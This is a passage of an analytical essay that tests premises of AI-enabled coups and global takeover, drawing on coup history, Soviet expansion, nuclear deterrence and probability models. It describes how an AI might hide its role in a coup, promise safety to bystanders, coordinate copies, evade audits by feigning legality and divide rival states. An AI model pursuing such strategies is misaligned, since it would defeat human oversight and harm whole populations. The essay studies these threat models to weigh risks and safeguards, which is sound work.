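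Such an AI might not unite everyone against it, as the earlier example of the commander shows. Suppose an AI victory would leave everyone in the country 10 points worse off, whatever they had done. The commander thinks one company can't change the result, so this lowers the value of joining, fighting and waiting by the same amount. He still fights for the government only if he puts the coup's chances below 0.2.

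He would choose differently if waiting no longer kept him safe. Suppose the AI would treat everyone, including its allies, as badly as it treats those who fought it, so he gets −5 if it wins, whatever he does. If the government survives, he gets 0 for having fought and −1 for having waited. He should then fight unless he is certain the AI will win.

Something like this happened in Russia in 1919, when deserters returned to the Red Army because staying at home wouldn't have saved their land from the Whites. An AI would therefore have good reason to promise safety to anyone who stood aside. Whether its opponents united would depend largely on whether they believed that promise. They would have no record of its past conduct as a ruler to judge it by, and no court could enforce the promise.

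Public dislike of autonomous weapons could make resistance more likely. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers public opinion in nine countries, predicts that people will support military AI least when it uses lethal force with full autonomy. But people who disapprove of a weapon would not necessarily risk their lives to resist it.

An AI could avoid much of this hostility by hiding its role. People who thought they were watching a struggle between two generals would have the usual reasons to stay at home. The AI would have to keep its role secret until it no longer needed the public to acquiesce, and the secret might come out while human soldiers still controlled most weapons.

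### Copies as fellow plotters

Human plotters risk betrayal each time they recruit someone. Copies of one AI might share the same aims, so they could work together without bargaining over who will rule. They might also act alike without exchanging messages, because each could work out what the others would do.

The number of AI copies involved could still expose a plot. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, the chance that none did would be only 37 per cent. Real copies would not be fully independent, since whatever led one to talk or stay silent might affect many or all of the others in the same way. A plot among copies could therefore be either much less or much more likely to be exposed than one among the same number of people.

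AI systems from other developers would also endanger the plot. They would have no reason to side with a rival's model just because it was also an AI, and people could use them to watch it. This protection would be weak if one company were far ahead of the rest or if the systems found a common interest.

### Keeping power without people

Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to civilians because so many people were dissatisfied. He thinks powerful AI would change this by letting rulers replace people who refused to cooperate.

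In Sudduth and Bell's data, insiders, protesters or assassins removed 81 per cent of the dictators who lost power against their will. Loyal machines could protect a ruler against all three, and an AI ruler with many copies would be very hard to assassinate. The risk of losing power would not necessarily fall by 81 per cent, because a ruler who avoids a coup goes on to face other dangers, such as foreign armies.

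If AI systems ran a human ruler's army and police, he might also lose power to those systems, or to the engineers and anyone else who could change their software, even if he were safe from his officers. Like a palace guard, they would be close enough to overthrow him. An AI that ruled for itself would depend on workers, who could strike, at least until it could maintain its own computers, power supply and robots.

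The fourth premise is weakest for an AI that governs through human allies, since it would still face all the usual threats to a new ruler. The premise is more plausible for a ruler with a fully automated army and economy, but no coup leader or junta has had these.

### How far states relied on AI by late 2026

Armed forces were already using AI in combat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Russia's Lancet drone used an Nvidia computing module to track targets and that the US Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous drones. It adds that commanders increasingly relied on AI for broader tactical decisions. Some human control may be mostly nominal. *Beyond Killer Robots* cites research suggesting that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of what is happening and find it harder to intervene.

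Armies are still far from being able to carry out a coup without soldiers. Human troops decided the coup attempts in Benin in December 2025 and Niger in August 2026, although aircraft or drones helped. Outsiders can't measure exactly how much armies and ministries depended on AI by December 2026, partly because governments keep military uses of it secret.

AI companies were also relying on their own systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to work first for the companies that built them, and warned that this could let power build up undetected until it disrupted democratic institutions. They noted that by 2024 Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. According to Forethought, companies already used their models internally for months before releasing them, and Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos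 from the general public. For now, these facts make secret loyalties and exclusive access more pressing concerns than robot armies, though they don't show that anyone was planning to misuse the models.

### Safeguards

Forethought's proposals for preventing AI-enabled coups resemble coup-proofing in several ways:

- **Several suppliers.** Governments would buy military AI from more than one company and make sure that these companies didn't all rely on the same underlying model.
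- **Divided command.** No single person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Large operations might need approval from several officials.
- **Legal limits on orders.** AI systems would refuse illegal orders, and there might be a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.
- **Audits.** Independent experts would examine systems and their training for hidden loyalties.
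- **Off-switches.** People could shut down autonomous weapons by a means that didn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Stix and colleagues add rules about who may use a company's most advanced systems, and oversight bodies to supervise their use inside the company.

Most of these measures would also hinder an AI acting for itself. An audit that can find loyalty to a company's boss may also find aims that nobody intended. Legal limits might help less, because an AI that only pretended to follow the law would ignore them when it acted.

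The history of coup-proofing suggests a problem with relying on several AI suppliers. De Bruin found that rival forces resist coups mainly because their members fear losing their status if the plotters win. AI systems from a second company would not have this fear. Unless their training gave them another reason to resist, they might form part of Davidson's inactive 90 per cent.

Governments may also decide that the drawbacks of divided systems are too great. The merger of South Korea's security agencies, which later helped Chun take power, had a sound military purpose. A country that fears falling behind a rival in military AI would face similar pressure to choose a single supplier and a simple chain of command. Forethought warns that such a crisis could lead armed forces to deploy systems before anyone had checked them properly.

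## Whether seizing one state extends to all of humanity

A ruler with a fully automated army would still start with only one country. The fifth premise, that seizing one or a few states is enough to control humanity, therefore needs its own evidence.

### No world government to seize

Coup plotters can take a country in a day because so much of its power passes through a few offices. A state has one government and one chain of command, and its soldiers and officials mostly agree on who may give orders. The world as a whole has no such centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an international system without a central authority, in which states rely on their own strength because they can't count on help. The United Nations has no army of its own, and its secretary-general can't command any country's soldiers, so seizing its headquarters wouldn't give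 plotters control of its member states.

The coordination game that Singh describes also applies only within one country. A Brazilian colonel who expects a coup in Brasília to succeed has a reason to join it because the winners will soon control his career, but a French colonel has no such reason, even if he is certain the coup will succeed.

Foreign governments can also work against the plotters. After Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, foreign governments still recognised him as president, and the United States gave him refuge. The Organization of American States called for a trade embargo, and the UN later added one on oil and weapons. These measures did not remove the junta. In September 1994 the United States sent about 20,000 troops. The junta's leaders agreed to step down while the first aircraft were on their way, and Aristide returned the next month.

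Haiti was poor, weak and close to the United States. No group of countries could remove plotters who had seized the United States itself. But the fifth premise would still be false if other countries stayed independent, and nuclear-armed countries could threaten a nuclear strike against anyone who tried to take them over.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Suppose someone has to seize all nine and has a 50 per cent chance in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of seizing all nine is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2 per cent. If a single cause decides all nine outcomes together, the chance is 50 per cent, which is the maximum because seizing all nine can't be likelier than seizing any one of them.

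Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance that all nine fall |
|---|---|
| The outcomes are independent | 0.2% |
| The states form three groups, and a separate cause decides each group | 12.5% |
| There is a 10% chance that one cause decides all nine, and otherwise the outcomes are independent | 5.2% |
| One cause decides all nine | 50% |
| The first state falls with a 50% chance, but the others take fright and each then falls with only a 20% chance | About 1 in 780,000 |

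In the third row, a small chance of a common cause makes success everywhere more than 26 times as likely as in the first row.

The 50 per cent chance is generous because it comes from coup attempts whose plotters mostly chose their moment, and because coups hardly ever happen in several of the nine states. Pakistan is an exception. General Pervez Musharraf seized power there in 1999, a year after the country tested its first nuclear weapons, but this gave him no power over India or any other state. If the chance were 5 per cent in each state and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all nine falling would be about two in a trillion.

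### Whether AI would be a common cause

Independence is a reasonable assumption for most human plotters, because they rarely have allies in nine armies. It is less safe for AI, because copies of one model can work for many governments at once. If training had given the model a hidden aim, every copy might have it, and all could act within the same hour. The last row of the table would then not apply, because no government's fall would have warned the others.

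But one model could determine all nine outcomes only if all nine states depended on it. China and Russia are unlikely to let an American model run their armies, and the United States is just as unlikely to use a Chinese one. The assumption of three groups may be more accurate, with one set of suppliers for the United States and its allies, another for China and its partners, and a third for states that trust neither.

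Separate models could still have similar flaws. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on US companies' training methods for its R1 model. Two models trained in similar ways might both end up seeking power, though probably as rivals.

An AI that tried to take nine countries at the same moment might also succeed in some and fail in others, because one could have automated its army while another still relied on conscripts and paper orders. Nuclear weapons would be especially hard to reach. In its account of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, the Pakistani newspaper The News reported that researchers believed nuclear command systems used AI only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring, not for launch or targeting decisions.

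If the chance of seizing each state were 50 per cent, widespread use of the same AI would therefore make 0.2 per cent too low as a general estimate of the chance of seizing all nine. But that chance would be near 50 per cent only if nine rival governments entrusted their defences to systems that fail together, and they have strong reasons not to.

### Attempts to spread the Russian Revolution

The Bolsheviks also hoped that a common cause would bring down many governments. War had left much of Europe hungry and angry, and socialist parties in many countries already shared a vocabulary and a programme. In March 1919 the Bolsheviks founded the Communist International to promote revolutions abroad. Its head, Zinoviev, predicted that all of Europe would be communist within a year.

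Germany mattered most, and at first it seemed to be following Russia. Workers' and soldiers' councils formed in November 1918 and the Kaiser fell. But in December a national congress of these councils voted overwhelmingly for early elections to a national assembly. In January 1919 armed revolutionaries, including members of the new Communist Party, occupied newspaper offices in Berlin. The Social Democratic government, unlike Kerensky's, found troops willing to fight for it, and they crushed the rising in about a week. Officers murdered its best-known leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht.

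In Munich, the capital of Bavaria, anarchists and radical socialists declared a soviet republic in April 1919, and Communists took it over a week later. The elected Bavarian government fled to Bamberg and asked the national government for help. Tens of thousands of soldiers and right-wing volunteers, many from other parts of Germany, captured Munich in early May and killed hundreds of people. The revolutionaries had seized a regional capital with little trouble, but they could not hold it against forces from the rest of the country.

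Hungary came closest to success. Its government resigned in March 1919 rather than accept an Allied demand to withdraw from more territory. The Social Democrats then merged with the Communists, whose leader Béla Kun was in prison, and the new party took power almost without violence. Kun's army invaded Slovakia and set up a soviet republic there, which lasted about three weeks. He hoped that the Red Army would reach him through Ukraine, but a mutiny there and Denikin's advance stopped it. Romanian troops defeated Kun's army and entered Budapest in August, after his government had lasted 133 days.

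In 1920 the Bolsheviks tried to spread their revolution to Poland with their own army. Polish troops had captured Kyiv in May, and the Red Army drove them back and followed them into Poland. It brought a committee of Polish Communists, who set up the beginnings of a new government in Białystok. The Bolsheviks expected Polish workers to welcome them, but most Poles saw a Russian invasion, and many volunteered to fight it. The Polish army, which also had French weapons and advisers, defeated the Red Army outside Warsaw in August.

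These outcomes were not independent, because the same war and the same example from Russia had encouraged revolutionaries in several countries within about 18 months. But the war and Russia's example led to attempts much more reliably than to lasting governments. The German government kept enough soldiers to survive, a neighbour invaded Hungary, and national loyalty outweighed class loyalty in Poland.

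The test of the fifth premise is a little unfair, because the Bolsheviks were fighting for survival at home and had few troops to spare. They could do better when they had enough troops, as in 1921, when the Red Army helped Mongolian revolutionaries take power in a thinly populated country with no strong protector. The revolutionaries' party ruled for about seven decades.

### Eastern Europe, 1944–1948

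A much stronger Soviet Union had more success after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1948, Communists gained control of Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and the Soviet zone of Germany. They often used methods familiar from coups, such as taking over the police, arresting rivals and splitting other parties, but Soviet troops were present in all five places.

Hungary shows how much foreign military support mattered. In the free election of November 1945 the Communists won only 17 per cent of the vote, against 57 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, but they still got the interior ministry, which controlled the police. In February 1947 Soviet forces arrested the Smallholders' general secretary, Béla Kovács, and by June the party's prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, had resigned under threat while abroad. The Communists won despite their election defeat because the Soviet army supported them,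 whereas Kun, who had started in 1919 with a united left and no fighting in the capital, lost to a foreign army.

That army had got there by defeating Germany and its allies in a war that killed some 27 million Soviet people. The political takeovers needed few forces only because this conquest had come first.

In Yugoslavia and Albania, by contrast, local Communist partisans won power largely by themselves, which made both countries harder for Moscow to control. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, quarrelled with Stalin in 1948, and Stalin could not remove him. An AI that helped friendly groups to power in many countries might have similar trouble keeping them obedient.

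Czechoslovakia is the hardest case to classify. Soviet troops had left at the end of 1945, so no occupying army supported the Communists when they took full power in February 1948. They had won a free election in 1946 with 38 per cent of the vote, which gave them the posts of prime minister and interior minister. When 12 ministers from other parties resigned over Communist control of the police, the Communists sent armed workers' militias into the streets and organised a short general strike. The defence minister, who sympathised with them, kept the army out of the dispute, and President Edvard Beneš gave in after five days.

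Supporters of the fifth premise can fairly cite Czechoslovakia as a case in which a dominant power gained control of another country without invading it. But the Communists there were already in government and had far more popular support than Hungary's Communists did. Beneš also had to consider that Soviet forces in neighbouring countries might intervene if he resisted. Historians can't measure how much this fear influenced him. The party might have been strong enough to succeed without it, but the party's strength and the fear of intervention together left him very little ability to resist.

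Large Communist parties in countries without Soviet troops did worse. The French party won about 28 per cent of the vote in November 1946, not far below the Czechoslovak party's share, and lost its places in the government six months later.

### Seizing the country that leads in AI

Forethought's reply to all this is that one country may be enough if it leads in AI, as the United States did in 2025 and China might in future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the world's government in practice. The argument has five steps:

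1. Someone seizes the country that leads in AI.
2. That country's lead grows.
3. The lead becomes large enough to dominate the others.
4. The others don't stop it in time.
5. The country uses its dominance to control them.

The first step, seizing the country that leads in AI, is harder than seizing an average state. If that country is the United States, the plotters face an old and rich democracy, and such countries have the fewest coups. A coup could also damage the lead the plotters hoped to use, for example if AI researchers fled abroad or allies stopped supplying equipment. Both problems would be smaller for a sitting president who took power gradually.

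### How a lead could grow

Forethought explains the second step with a simple model of growth. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size forever. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output directly into more workers, which produce more output, and so on. Its growth rate may then rise as it gets bigger. Output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

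where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the speed. Suppose that one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world has 40 per cent, and that they don't trade or share technology. If time 1 is the point at which the larger bloc's output would become infinite (which no real economy could reach), the model gives:

| Time | Larger bloc | Rest of the world | Larger bloc's share |
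|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

In this model, the larger bloc pulls away because it starts out bigger, even if its technology and policies are no better. The United States has only about 25 per cent of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading with one another. To prevent this, the leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent.

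The United States and its allies already have more than half between them. After a coup in Washington, however, some of those allies might leave, because they would have more reason to worry about being next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can combine to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

Forethought considers copying the most serious objection, because countries that are behind can adopt inventions they didn't make. American AI companies would also earn a great deal by selling their systems' work abroad. An AI in the United States might direct workers in German factories, and the robots they built would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the United States would have to block many profitable sales, which Forethought doubts it would normally do. A group that had staged a coup might, since it would want power more than general prosperity and could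 use obedient AI to enforce the ban.

A coup could supply the ruthlessness that the economic route needs, but it would be less able to replace imports. No country can make advanced computer chips by itself, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third for a while. A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* is less worried about rivals copying the leading country's research, because once AI systems did all the sensitive work, there would be no human experts, or spies among them, to leak it. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

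A leader could also claim resources that nobody yet uses. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the first country to put solar power stations across the solar system might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. But it isn't clear that a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of these resources if others saw what was happening.

### Whether the others would stop it

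Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its economic argument, but other countries could not be expected to rule it out. How much time they would have to act depends on how fast machines can make more machines. Forethought imagines a company that starts with $1 trillion of factories and equipment, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. If it doubled every year, which Forethought thinks more likely soon after AI can do most human work, the same growth would take nine years. Governments might fail to act within nine months, but nine years would span several elections and give them more time to decide whether to intervene.

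Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act early against any country that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work). The country would face hacking, sabotage by insiders and, as a last resort, missile attacks on its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat would deter countries from trying, and they call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

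*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. It says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack as a rival progresses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over research that looks harmless, but they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

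An open coup in the leading country could give foreign governments the clear warning they would otherwise lack. Those that had tolerated an elected president's AI programme might not tolerate a dictator's. A slow self-coup would give them less warning, and an AI that ruled secretly through a president might give them none.

### Whether the last step is conquest

A dominant country doesn't automatically control the others. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the largest economy and the only nuclear weapons, yet it did not prevent the Communist takeovers in Eastern Europe or the Communist victory in China. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want to start another war. A dictator with a larger lead might be less restrained, but he would have to use or threaten force.

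IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines China as almost completely disempowered by another country's superintelligence if either the Communist Party has lost power entirely or China is no longer a great power. These outcomes are very different, since most countries are not great powers and still govern themselves. The economic route could easily produce the second outcome without the first.

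To go further against a nuclear-armed state, the leader would probably have to make that state's nuclear weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence in place, from a "strategic monopoly", which ends it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, describes how AI might help to end deterrence, for example by finding submarines and missiles or by attacking command centres with autonomous weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" and thinks a lead of only months might be enough.

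In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence, which could do most mental work as well as capable people, would let a country take much territory from a nuclear-armed one. A country that can still destroy some of the attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however many drones the attacker has. It can also resist threats over its vital interests. If its missiles stopped working, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance.

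Arithmetic supports Fearon. If a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. But this assumes that the warheads succeed or fail independently. As in the calculation about the nine states, a common cause could disable them all at once, such as a cyberattack that cut every warhead off from its commanders.

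*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on the possibility of retaliation. In its model, a nuclear first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if this fails and I is the cost of trying. With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 if the chance is one half, and 10,000 if it is 1 per cent. The model has no such protection against the first country to reach AGI, because it assumes that this country dominates its rival completely and need not fear retaliation. That assumption is exactly what Fearon disputes, so the model can't settle the argument.

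If the leader disarmed other countries and then sent in machines to rule them, this would be conquest in the ordinary sense. If they surrendered because they knew the leader could do this, nobody might die, but they would still have yielded to the threat of conquest. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Even that conquest depended on defections, since many thousands of soldiers from peoples hostile to the Aztecs fought beside a much smaller Spanish force, but it also required a long siege of the capital.

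The leading-state argument therefore saves the fifth premise only if the leading country is vastly superior to everyone else. A coup could explain how a small group gained that country, but not how it gained the rest of the world. An optimist who says that an AI would have to conquer the world could accept most of this and reply that the AI would still have to do so, only later. Threatened countries might also fight back early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid being conquered.

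### How many states are enough

An AI takeover could succeed without the AI governing every country. A few isolated states could keep their own governments while the AI controlled humanity's future, much as North Korea governs itself today but has little influence on how the rest of the world develops.

An AI's chance of success depends on how many states it must seize. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of seizing each of the nine nuclear-armed states, it would have a 0.2 per cent chance of seizing all nine, a 9 per cent chance of seizing at least seven and a 50 per cent chance of seizing at least five. Which states it held would also matter, since an AI that held five of them but not the United States, Russia or China would be in a poor position.

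Seizing one state would not give an AI control of all humanity if the remaining states could still stop it. They might do so by destroying the computers and power stations it relied on, or by building rival AI systems. Some countries without nuclear weapons could also be important if the AI still needed new chips. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing them.

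The remaining states would also have to act together, and without a world government, nobody could order them to resist. Each might hope that another would take the risk of attacking first, or might make a separate deal to be left alone. An AI could encourage these divisions without seizing any more governments. Rendall and colleagues quote researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.
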